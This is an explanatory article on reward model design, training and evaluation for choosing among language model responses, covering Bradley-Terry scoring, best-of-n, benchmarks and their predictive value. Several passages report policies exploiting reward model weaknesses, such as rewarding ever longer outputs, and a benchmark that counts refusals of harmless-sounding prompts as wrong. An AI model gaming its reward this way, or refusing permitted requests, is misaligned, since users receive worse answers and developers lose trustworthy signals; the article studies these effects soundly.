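# Reward model architectures for choosing among language model responses

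## How a score decides which response is used

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score. Developers train it on human judgements so that responses people prefer get higher scores. They use it in place of human graders because a language model can produce far more text than people could read and grade. The scores determine which of several possible responses a user sees, or which kind of response the language model learns to give more often.

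Researchers in this field call the language model a policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks actions. Given a prompt, the policy assigns a probability to every possible response, so sending the same prompt four times will usually produce four different responses, called candidates. Suppose a user asks who the president of South Africa is. The answers below are invented, but the scores are the first row of a worked example in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

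| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| A. "As of my last update it is Cyril Ramaphosa, but check a recent source." | 0.7 |
| B. "Jacob Zuma." | 0.3 |
| C. "Cyril Ramaphosa." | 0.5 |
| D. "I am not sure." | 0.2 |

The system returns A, and the user never sees the other three. This procedure is called best-of-n, and it does not change the language model. In the notation of *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026), the policy draws n independent responses y₁, …, yₙ to a prompt x, the reward model computes r(x, yᵢ) for each, and the system returns the response with the largest value. Because the system returns only the top-ranked response, the reward model could badly misjudge how B compares with D without affecting the user, while a modest error between A and C would change the answer.

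### From comparisons to scores

People are poor at scoring quality consistently. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had this problem in early experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, and found on synthetic tasks that comparisons were almost as useful as absolute scores. Reward models are therefore usually trained on people's choices between responses. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give a real example for the South African question in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", another named Ramaphosa and advised the user to verify it, and the human judge chose the second.

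Judges often disagree. The labelers whom Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A model of such data has to treat each choice as a matter of chance, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

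The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. The gap of 0.4 between candidates A and B in the table gives about 60%, and a gap of 3 would give 95%. The difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that a judge prefers the first response.

Training looks for the scores under which the choices people made are most probable. That amounts to minimising, on average over the labelled pairs, the loss

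−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

If the judge prefers A to B, the loss on that pair is −log 0.60, or about 0.51. If the judge prefers B, the loss is about 0.91, and training moves the two scores towards each other and eventually past each other. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score gap has magnitude 1 − σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly affect training, and the model learns mostly from pairs it ranks wrongly or narrowly.

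The loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 5 to all four scores in the table changes neither the gaps nor the fit to the comparisons, and A still wins. The constant can be 5 for one prompt and −2 for the next, and comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't be used to detect this. Developers fix the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that their labelers' demonstrations averaged zero, and Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did the same with human-written reference summaries. These conventions set one constant for the whole model and leave the offsets between prompts undetermined.

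This is harmless for best-of-n, which never compares scores across prompts, but other procedures do. Lambert's example has five prompts with four candidates each, and one way to choose training examples from it is to take the five highest scores overall. None of the fifth prompt's candidates would be chosen, because the best of them scores 0.6. Adding 0.5 to all four of its scores would get at least three of them chosen, even though the probability of a judge preferring one of them to another would not change. Having judges compare responses to different prompts could put the scores on a common scale. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) tested this design in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*.

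Best-of-n tolerates even more changes to the scores, because any transformation that preserves their order leaves the winner the same. For example, doubling every score changes the Bradley-Terry probabilities (the 60% above becomes 69%) but not the winner. Sun and colleagues use this property to argue that a reward model used only for selection needs to order responses correctly, while well-calibrated probabilities are useful but not required.

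Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. It gives each item its own score, which works when every item is compared often. In one public arena for chatbots that Sun and colleagues describe, 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average. But a response in a reward model's training data typically appears in only one comparison, and the reward model must then score responses that nobody has compared. Springall's 1973 version of the Bradley-Terry model made the score a linear function of measured features, or covariates, so that a new item could be scored from its features alone. Ziegler and colleagues in effect took the features from a language model. They started with a random linear function of the final embedding in a version of GPT-2, where an embedding is the vector of internal activations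 that the model uses to represent a text. Stiennon and colleagues, and then Ouyang and colleagues, kept this single-number output in larger models.

### What a designer has to choose

The backbone of a reward model is the language model that turns the prompt and response into an embedding, and the head is the small function that turns the embedding into a score. Reward models differ mostly in a few decisions about these two parts and how to train them.

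The designer first chooses the representation that the head takes as input. A language model computes a vector at every token (a word or piece of a word), and the common choice, according to Lambert, is the vector at the last real token of the response. It is the only one that can reflect the whole response, because the model works from left to right and each vector draws only on the text up to that point. Another option is to average the vectors across positions. Liu and colleagues list vector lengths of 768 components for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and 12,288 for GPT-3.

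The designer must also decide whether to train the backbone. If the backbone is frozen, each response has a fixed embedding that can be computed once and stored. Fitting a linear head under the Bradley-Terry model then reduces to logistic regression on the difference between two embeddings, as in Springall's version, with 4,096 weights to estimate in the LLaMA case. Retraining the backbone means adjusting billions of parameters, which takes more computation. The embedding can then shift towards whatever separates good answers from bad ones, which matters if the original embedding represents that distinction poorly. However, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, warn that the new training objective can distort what the backbone learned in pretraining and make the scores less reliable on unfamiliar text.

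The head can be linear, a small neural network, or a set of boosted trees, which are small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before. A linear head computes a weighted sum of the embedding's components, so a one-unit change in a component changes the score by the same amount whatever the other components are. Networks and trees can represent interactions, such as a feature that raises the score of a coding answer but lowers the score of a condolence letter. This flexibility should matter most when the backbone is frozen, since a retrained backbone can learn an embedding for which a weighted sum is enough.

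Bradley-Terry is the default loss, with several variants in use. Ziegler and colleagues had labelers pick the best of four responses and trained the reward model to predict their choice. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine responses, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. When they shuffled those pairs into the data as if they were unrelated, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together fixed this. For Llama 2, Meta added a margin to the loss, so that a strongly preferred response had to outscore the other by more, but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. Sun and colleagues instead train an ordinary classifier on individual responses to predict whether each one won or lost its comparison, and use the classifier's log-odds as the score.

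A reward model can also output a probability distribution or text instead of a single number. A distribution over possible scores, or over verdict words such as "yes" and "no", can represent uncertainty. A generative reward model writes a critique or a verdict, and the system extracts a score or a choice from it. Pan and colleagues say the advantages of this approach include readable reasons and the option to sample several judgements and take a majority vote.

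The reward model designs that matter for choosing among responses score each response as a whole. Reward models for mathematics sometimes score every token or every step of a solution instead.

### Two uses of the same score

In best-of-n sampling, the system generates n responses to a user's prompt and returns the one with the highest score. This needs no further training, but the system has to generate n responses to return one. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* notes that a larger n raises the expected score of the selected response. It does not necessarily improve the response's quality, because a larger sample also includes more responses that the reward model overrates. In rejection sampling, a closely related method, developers then train the language model on the selected responses.

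The other use is to train the policy on the scores directly, which researchers often set up as a contextual bandit problem. In such a problem, an agent sees a situation, takes one action, receives a reward for that action alone and moves on to a new situation. Here the situation is the prompt, the action is the response and the reward is the score. Ouyang and colleagues describe their training environment as a bandit environment that presents a random customer prompt, takes a response, returns a reward and ends the episode.

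A response may run to hundreds of tokens, and one could treat each token as an action of its own, with the text so far as the state. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used, works at that level. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue that the finer view is unnecessary here. The reward model scores only finished responses, so no token earns a true reward along the way. Nor does the environment hold any surprises, because choosing a token simply makes the text one token longer. The rewards along the way therefore add up to the final score, and the probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. One can then apply REINFORCE, a basic learning rule from 1992, to the response as a unit:

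change in the policy's parameters ∝ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. Responses with high scores become more probable in proportion to their scores. In experiments with Llama and Pythia models, Ahmadian and colleagues found that treating the whole response as one action preserved performance and sped up learning considerably.

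Under the bandit view, a long answer with one false sentence gets a single score, which doesn't show where the error is. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls such feedback sparse and describes a partial remedy that spreads the score over the tokens according to the attention weights in the reward model's last layer. Many practical systems are hybrids. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, add a penalty at each token for drifting from the original policy. The penalty is meant to limit overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

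The per-prompt constant has no effect on this use either, at least in the ideal case. With such a penalty of strength τ, the best attainable policy gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r/τ). Adding a constant to every score for a prompt multiplies all of these weights by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are normalized to sum to one.

When the feedback consists of comparisons, the agent offers two responses and learns only which one the judge preferred. This problem is called a contextual dueling bandit. Gathering new comparisons while the policy trains can help, because the policy's responses drift away from those the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues trained policies with and without new comparisons. For summaries of Reddit posts, labelers preferred the policy trained with new comparisons 71% of the time, but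 for simple matters of style they made little difference.

### Bias and variance in the scores

In both uses, errors in the scores affect the outcome. There are two kinds of error: bias, which more data of the same kind does not remove, and variance, which changes with the training sample or random seed.

A preference for long answers is the standard example of bias. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, the model-written summaries that labelers preferred to human-written ones were also longer. Controlling for length reduced this preference by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65% for the larger model. A reward model that learns from such choices will add points for length, and training it on ten times as many choices by the same labelers would only make its estimate of that bonus more precise. Whether the bonus is an error depends on the purpose, since a longer summary can also cover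 more. But if 0.3 of candidate A's score of 0.7 in the table came from length alone, then without it A would have scored 0.4 and the system would have returned C. Adding the same 0.3 to all four candidates would not have changed the choice, so only the part of the bias that differs between candidates affects which response is returned.

One can measure the variance in a reward model's scores by training the model repeatedly. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports ten heads trained on the same data with the same frozen Gemma-2B-it backbone. Their scores for the same response had variances between 3 and 14. Some of this variance is harmless, because each model settles on its own zero point, which shifts all its scores by the same amount. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) separates this shift from the rest of the variance with another set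 of ten, scoring on a scale from 1 to 20. The raw scores had a median variance of 3.8 on chat prompts, a standard deviation of about 2 points. The shift cancels when the rejected response's score is subtracted from the preferred one's, and the mean variance of that difference was 2.4 on chat and only 0.09 on reasoning problems. The training seed can therefore matter a good deal for which chat response wins, but hardly at all for the reasoning pairs.

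A small head on a frozen backbone should, according to textbook statistics, have more bias and less variance than a fully retrained model, because it has much less freedom to fit noise in its training sample. The ten Gemma heads are a reason not to rely too heavily on this prediction. Because they share a backbone, comparing them also can't reveal how much the scores depend on the backbone's random initialization. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) varied that initialization as well. Its reward models had similar accuracy on data like their training data but disagreed on new kinds of data, especially when their backbones came from different pretraining runs.

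## How reward models are checked against human preferences

Testers usually check a reward model on pairs of responses that people have compared and that were not in its training data. The model scores both responses, and its pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Random guessing would give 50%. The size of the margin doesn't affect this measure, so a margin of 0.01 counts the same as a margin of 5. Every pair also has equal weight, although best-of-n depends only on which response ranks first.

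A reward model's accuracy across pairs of responses can be a poor guide to whether it selects the best one, as with the four answers about the president of South Africa. The reward model ranked them A, C, B, D, so the system returns A. If people would rank them C, A, B, D, the model orders five of the six pairs correctly, an accuracy of 83%, but the system returns their second choice. If people would rank them A, D, B, C, the system returns the answer they prefer, even though the model orders only three pairs correctly, which is no better than guessing.

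With more candidates, a high average accuracy can hide a worse failure. A hundred candidates form 4,950 pairs. If a reward model gives the worst response the highest score and orders the other 99 perfectly, it gets only 99 pairs wrong. Its accuracy is 98%, but best-of-100 returns the worst response. If it instead orders the ten best responses at random and everything else correctly, its accuracy is about 99.5%, and best-of-100 returns the best response one time in ten. This second failure may matter little, since the ten could be almost equally good, but accuracy alone doesn't show how much worse the chosen response is than the best one.

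### Measures closer to actual use

One remedy is to test selection directly, by giving the reward model one right response and several wrong ones and passing it only if it scores the right one highest. With three wrong responses, a model that guesses would pass 25% of the time. A model that scores the right response above each wrong one 90% of the time would pass only 73% of such tests if its errors were independent. *RM-OPD* (2026) reports results on a benchmark called RMB for both pairs and this larger format, called best-of-n. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model acting as judge, scored 77.7% on pairs and 59.7% on best-of-n. A version of RM-R1, a model trained specifically to judge, scored 78.9% and 65.4%, so its lead was 1.2 points on pairs and 5.7 on best-of-n.

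Rank correlation compares whole orderings. For the candidate responses to a single prompt, Kendall's rank correlation equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus one if there are no ties, so it adds no information. More often, researchers use the reward model to judge thousands of comparisons between language models, then check the resulting ranking of those models against one based on human votes. Errors on single responses then average out. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as judge, agreed with only 67% of individual votes, yet its ranking of 20 language models had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking. That is good enough for a leaderboard, but the errors don't average out in best-of-n, because each user sees only one chosen response.

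If a trusted measure of quality g exists, such as whether a program passes its tests, one can record the true reward of the best-of-n pick:

E[g(y\*)], where y\* is the candidate with the highest r(x, y) among n samples

Frick and colleagues plot this for n from 1 to 32, alongside the curve for a perfect selector. The gap between the curves is the quality lost to the reward model's errors. On one set of coding problems, many of the reward models' curves began to fall as n grew, which is overoptimisation. One limitation is that most requests have no such g.

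The win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the picked response to one from a reference model. The Google DeepMind study *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) used it to compare ways of gathering feedback. For each of 2,048 prompts, an agent picked the highest-scoring of 100 responses from the small language model Gemini Nano, and a simulated judge compared the pick with one ordinary Nano response. A win rate of 50% would mean that selection had brought no improvement. Of these measures, the win rate is closest to what a user would notice, but it depends on the reference model, the number of responses to pick from and the judge, so win rates from different studies are rarely comparable.

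A reward model can do well on all of these and still imply the wrong probabilities. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) compared stated and actual success rates for a large set of reward models and found that well-calibrated models also tend to be accurate.

### How the main benchmarks are built

Benchmarks differ mostly in where their responses come from and how their makers decide which response is better. The Allen Institute for AI's *RewardBench*, which Nathan Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. Its launch post lists four categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Many of the rejected responses contain a definite fault, such as a bug or a false statement.

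*RM-Bench* (2024) builds on the same prompts, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues note in *RewardBench 2* (2025). It varies the length and style of the responses to test whether a reward model can choose the better one regardless of presentation. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 529 prompts on mathematics, 228 on code, 441 on safety and 129 on chat. Unit tests determine the labels for code, and known answers determine those for mathematics. For chat, the benchmark's creators produced the rejected response by inserting factual errors into a good one. Of the safety prompts, 157 only sound dangerous, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game, and refusing to answer them counts as wrong.

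JudgeBench also uses pairs in which one response is objectively correct. According to *FastGuide* (2026), the wrong response is plausible, and both responses in a pair come from the same language model. A reward model therefore can't score well by recognising which language model usually gives better answers.

RMB takes its prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and its labels from language model judges. It scores reward models separately on helpfulness and harmlessness, using both pairwise and best-of-n tests.

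Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark by Frick and colleagues, has two parts. The first consists of 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous language models. The second has 2,555 prompts from existing tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following, each with 32 responses from a single language model. Automatic checks mark every response as right or wrong. Frick and colleagues generally dropped prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of responses were right. Because the wrong responses are mistakes that language models made on their own, they resemble the errors a reward model has to detect in best-of-n more closely than planted errors do.

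RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users, and most come with one right and three wrong responses. For the factuality section, Malik and colleagues had GPT-4o label the responses and kept only the items that Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled the same way, which removed around 30%. A program checks whether responses follow precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. All four responses to each of these prompts come from the same language model, so that differences in general quality between models don't affect the comparison. The Ties section has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. To do well there, a reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one, with a larger gap between right and wrong answers than among the right ones.

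*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on responses that average about 3,000 tokens. In the reasoning section, each item is a pair of responses, and rules determine which answer is correct. Every other item has one chosen response and three rejected ones. GPT-4o wrote scoring criteria for each prompt and graded the responses against them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then had to confirm that the chosen response was better than the other three. The chosen responses are longer on average than the rejected ones (3,208 tokens against 2,741) and come mostly from large proprietary models. Huang and colleagues argue that detail is a real virtue in long answers, but a reward model that simply favors longer responses would also benefit from the difference in length.

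### Leading scores

The table groups recent published scores by the reward model's type of output. These scores are high but not the highest reported. They come from the benchmark papers, *Skill-RM* (2026), *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

| Benchmark | Single score (%) | Written judgement (%) | Distribution (%) | Sources |
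|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 95.1, INF-ORM 70B | 95.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.0, LDL-Reward 27B | Huang and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues |
| RewardBench 2 (one of four) | 84.1, Skywork-V2 8B | 85.0, Skill-RM 27B | 76.7, QRM 27B | Malik and colleagues; *Skill-RM* |
| RM-Bench | 92.8, Skywork-V2 8B | 93.8, Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5, QRM 8B | *Skill-RM*; Zhang and colleagues; Wang and colleagues |
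| RMB (pairs) | 81.2, Skywork-V2 8B | 83.9, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.2, DRM 8B | Wang and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues |
| PPE, human votes | 70.6, Skywork-V2 8B | 67.7, GPT-4o | 63.0, DRM 8B | Wang and colleagues |
| PPE, correctness | 75.1, Skywork-V2 8B | 69.2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9, LDL-Reward 27B | Wang and colleagues |
| JudgeBench | 80.0, Skywork-V2 8B | 85.2, Skill-RM 122B | 64.2, LDL-Reward 27B | *Skill-RM*; Wang and colleagues |
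| Long-form RewardBench | 74.9, Skywork-V2 3B | 74.6, GPT-4.1 | 68.4, LDL-Reward 27B | Huang and colleagues |

All three kinds of model score about 95% on the original RewardBench, near the maximum, and the first two kinds are also near the maximum on RM-Bench. Scores on RewardBench 2 vary widely between sections. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scores 98.4% on staying on topic and 96.7% on safety, but 66.3% on following precise instructions. The distribution models in the table are mostly older and trained on less data, so their lower scores are weak evidence about the output format itself.

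Small differences in procedure can change the scores more than the choice of reward model does. Zhang and colleagues report 92.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2 on RewardBench 2, but they converted the benchmark into pairs. An older Skywork model scores 79.7% in that version and 71.8% in the original. How ties are scored also matters, because a generative model that grades each response separately often gives several the same grade. Malik and colleagues award partial credit for ties, while Huang and colleagues count them as failures. On the long-form benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 40.8% when it graded responses one at a time and 73.6% when it chose among them.

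### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts results

In the largest study of best-of-n, Malik and colleagues used one language model to generate 16 responses to each prompt in seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models then picked one response per prompt. A reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly (0.87) with the average quality of its picks. *RM-Bench* likewise found that reward models with higher scores on its benchmark gave larger best-of-n gains in code and mathematics.

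A high correlation is easier to get when the reward models vary widely in quality, and it is harder to predict which of several good ones will work best. Malik and colleagues list full results for nine reasonably good reward models that share a lineage with the language model whose responses they select from. For these nine, the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 result is about 0.7, and it falls to about 0.35 when the weakest is excluded. The researchers used a fairly weak language model to generate the responses because stronger ones got so many answers right that a reward model had less to choose between.

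A reward model's average score over chat, safety and code can be a poor guide to its performance on one narrow use. In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, a generative reward model called FARE-8B beat both versions of RM-R1 by more than five points on average over five benchmarks. But when the task was to pick the best of ten answers to mathematics problems, FARE-8B reached 35.2% and RM-R1 reached 37.7%.

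The link to training is weaker. Malik and colleagues also trained one policy with PPO, using 17 reward models in turn. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's own lineage, with similar prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three trained on reversed preferences | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
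| Three built on a different language model | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two from the same lineage, trained on different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

Within the first group, a gap of nearly 20 points in benchmark accuracy made almost no difference to the trained policy. The three models with the highest benchmark scores were the best at selecting responses but among the worst for training. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between reward model and policy, and they advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model.

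Frick and colleagues ran the most direct test against human opinion. They had nine reward models label the same 128,000 responses to 8,000 prompts, then trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of labels with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs of chosen and rejected responses. Users of Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes among the resulting models and some baselines. Four of the nine trained models scored slightly below the original Llama model, although all nine reward models were popular and highly rated.

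Accuracy on PPE's human votes predicted these ratings best, with a correlation of 0.77. Correlation between leaderboards predicted almost nothing, and the RewardBench score correlated negatively with the ratings. Using a score close to a reward model's worst prompt category, instead of its average across categories, raised the best correlation to 0.80. The researchers suggest that training exploits whatever weakness a reward model has, so its weakest area would be more informative than its average.

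The correlation of 0.77 is uncertain, however, because it comes from only nine models. Its 95% interval by the standard formula runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and it was the best of many correlations the researchers computed. The benchmark votes and the final votes also came from users of the same website, so part of the correlation may reflect their shared taste. When the researchers adjusted the final ratings for style, the human-vote measures predicted them slightly less well, while the correctness measures predicted them as well as before.

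Later work mostly agrees that a reward model's accuracy is a poor predictor of training results. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained reward models from 7 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones produced better policies, but higher RewardBench scores did not always lead to better policies. How easily a policy could exploit the reward model mattered more, and the smallest model tended to reward longer and longer outputs. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that plain accuracy treats all ranking errors as equally harmful, when some are harmless or even help training. Its measures weight errors by their expected harm and usually predict training results better than accuracy does, though sometimes still weakly.

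A generative reward model can reach a correct verdict for bad reasons. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 20 to 30% of correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, and 44% did for one small model. *R-Align* (2026) found that, on three benchmarks, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of policies trained with such models. A score based on both the verdict and the reasoning had a correlation of 0.95 on one of the benchmarks. The reward models in that comparison were all between 73% and 76% accurate, so their accuracies varied too little to predict much.

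### Human disagreement as a limit on accuracy

No reward model can match every label when the judges contradict one another. Suppose two judges picked at random agree on a share a of the pairs. The best possible reward model always sides with the majority, and its expected accuracy against one judge's labels lies between

a and ½ + ½√(2a − 1)

The ceiling on a reward model's accuracy takes its lower value when judges are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and its upper value when every pair is equally contentious. The InstructGPT labelers agreed 73% of the time, which puts the ceiling between 73% and 84%. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang and colleagues cite agreement of about 63% for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, which puts the ceiling between 63% and 75.5%.

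Noisy labels also shrink the measured differences between reward models. If a random quarter of the labels are wrong, a model that is right on 90% of pairs will score 70%, and one that is right on 80% will score 65%. This problem affects PPE's human votes but largely not its correctness labels, so 71% on the votes may be closer to the highest attainable score for that set than 75% is for the correctness labels.

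Some disagreement reflects differences in taste or values, which more careful labelling would not remove. Wang and colleagues analysed a dataset in which several people rated the same response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The ratings differed by at least two points for 43% of responses, and 24% received both low and high ratings. In a second dataset, judges preferred different responses overall in 46% of pairs, although they were unanimous about harmlessness in 87%. A reward model that follows the majority loses accuracy for every minority vote, even though those votes may correctly reflect what the people who cast them wanted.

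### Simulated judges and gold reward models

Researchers often avoid human judges by using a gold reward model, a larger reward model whose scores they treat as the truth in an experiment. Dwaracherla and colleagues built theirs by adding a linear head to Gemini Pro, which is much larger than Gemini Nano, and retraining it on Anthropic's comparisons. To simulate a human vote between two responses, they picked the winner at random, using the Bradley-Terry model to calculate each response's probability of winning from the scores.

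On 75.5% of held-out helpfulness pairs, the simulator gave the higher score to the response that the human had chosen. If the 63% agreement figure holds for these pairs, that is about as high as the labels allow. This result doesn't show that the simulator is equally accurate on other kinds of response, such as the top pick from 100 Gemini Nano samples. The simulated votes will match human votes less than 75.5% of the time, because each simulated vote is a random draw that sometimes goes to the response with the lower score.

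When given the same query twice, the simulator chose the same label with an average probability of about 62%. This figure measures the randomness of its votes, not their accuracy, and a simulator with completely wrong scores could produce the same figure. Because of this randomness, even an agent that had learned the simulator's scores exactly would predict at most about 74.5% of its votes, by the formula above. Dwaracherla and colleagues point out that a single person would rarely be so inconsistent, and they interpret the votes as coming from a pool of different raters. The amount of noise is close to the human figure, but the noise may follow a different pattern. The simulated votes follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the agents' reward models assume the same model, which makes their task easier than learning from people who split into groups with opposing preferences.

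The main argument for gold reward models is that human comparisons are expensive to collect in the numbers these experiments need. One of the DeepMind agents might learn from 40,000 comparisons, more than three times the number of votes in the whole PPE experiment, and a fair test repeats this for several methods and random seeds. A simulator also gives the same scores every time, so experimenters can evaluate two methods in exactly the same way. They can raise or lower the noise in its votes, or remove it. Dwaracherla and colleagues removed it when they computed win rates, by averaging the simulator's probabilities instead of drawing votes. Because a gold model can score every candidate, experimenters can always find the true reward of a best-of-n pick, as the experiment defines it.

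The main objection is that a gold model may share a backbone, or at least a model family, with the reward models it grades. If both make the same error, the error counts as a success. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Each family of reward models ranked its own base model's responses higher than other reward models did. The effect was slight but statistically significant, and it persisted when they separated the reward models by training data. The DeepMind simulator and agents both come from the Gemini family.

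This bias probably did little harm in the DeepMind comparison, because every response came from Gemini Nano and would get a similar bonus. Shared biases about length or tone are more worrying, because length and tone differ from one candidate to the next. A larger, fully retrained gold model will avoid some of the errors of a small head on a frozen backbone, but it may still share errors that both backbones learned from similar pretraining text. A better safeguard is to repeat the experiment with a gold model from another family and see whether the same method wins.

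Benchmarks with labels from language models are open to the same objection, and in long-form writing these labels can change with the grading method. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade responses against detailed criteria. When GPT-4o instead chose directly among the four responses, it agreed with the final labels on only 47 to 60% of items in the four categories that used this procedure. Gold models are therefore more reliable for comparing methods under a fixed judge than for estimating how many people would prefer the result. That estimate still requires human votes on the responses that the finished system picks.

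## Linear scores on fixed embeddings

The simplest reward model combines a frozen backbone with a linear head. If e(x, y) is the embedding of prompt x followed by response y, the score is

r(x, y) = w · e(x, y)

where w holds one weight per component. The weights are all that training has to find. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a judge prefers A to B becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(w · (e_A − e_B))

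This is logistic regression on the difference between the two embeddings. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) leaves a constant term out of the score because only differences between scores matter.

### Fitting the weights

In an example with two-component embeddings, the current weights are w = (0.8, −0.5). Response A has the embedding (1.0, 0.4) and response B has (0.5, 0.9). A scores 0.8 × 1.0 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60 and B scores −0.05. The gap of 0.65 gives A a 65.7% chance of winning.

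Suppose the judge picks B. The gradient of the loss is then P(A preferred) times the difference between the embeddings, or 0.657 × (0.5, −0.5). A gradient step of size 0.5 subtracts half of this from w, which moves the weights to about (0.636, −0.336) and lowers A's predicted chance of winning from 65.7% to 61.9%. If the judge had picked A, the same step size would have raised it only to 67.6%, because the model already gave A the higher probability.

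These steps, repeated over all the comparisons, can't get stuck in a poor solution, because the loss is convex and any local minimum is also a global one. But the loss may have no minimum at all. If some w ranks every training pair correctly, doubling w makes every observed choice more probable, so the weights can grow without limit. This happens easily with real embeddings. With 4,096 components and fewer than 4,096 comparisons, such a w exists whenever the embedding differences are linearly independent, even if the judges chose at random.

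Ridge regularisation prevents this by adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, summed over the pairs. There is then exactly one solution, and it satisfies

λw = Σ (1 − pᵢ) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the preferred response's embedding minus the rejected one's, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the judge's actual choice. The fitted weights are therefore a sum of the differences dᵢ in the training data, in which the pairs with the lowest pᵢ count most. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) derive a version of this equation in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* and warn that AdamW, the optimiser they use, does not minimise this fixed objective, so the solution it reaches has to be measured. If the fit reaches the minimum, the random seed has no effect on the scores, and all of their variance comes from the sample of comparisons.

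### What the comparisons leave undetermined

The Fisher information measures how much the comparisons reveal about the weights:

I = Σ p(1 − p)(e_A − e_B)(e_A − e_B)ᵀ

The sum runs over the labelled pairs, and p is the probability that A wins. Shen and colleagues explain that, in large samples, the covariance matrix of the estimated weights is approximately the inverse of I. The variance of the estimated score gap between two responses whose embeddings differ by d is then dᵀI⁻¹d.

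A comparison adds a lot of information when the two embeddings are far apart and the result is hard to predict. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even contest and less than 0.05 when one response wins 95% of the time. Shen and colleagues compare the lopsided case to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. (The same formula can help decide which pairs to show to judges.)

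Suppose the training data consists of 100 comparisons whose embeddings all differ in the same way as A's and B's. The variance of the estimated gap between A and B is 1/(100 × 0.657 × 0.343), or 0.044, so the standard deviation is 0.21. If the estimate is 0.65, the 95% interval runs from about 0.24 to 1.06. This interval excludes zero, which is what matters for picking a response. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, build their method on the observation that the order of two responses is in doubt only when the interval contains zero, whatever its width.

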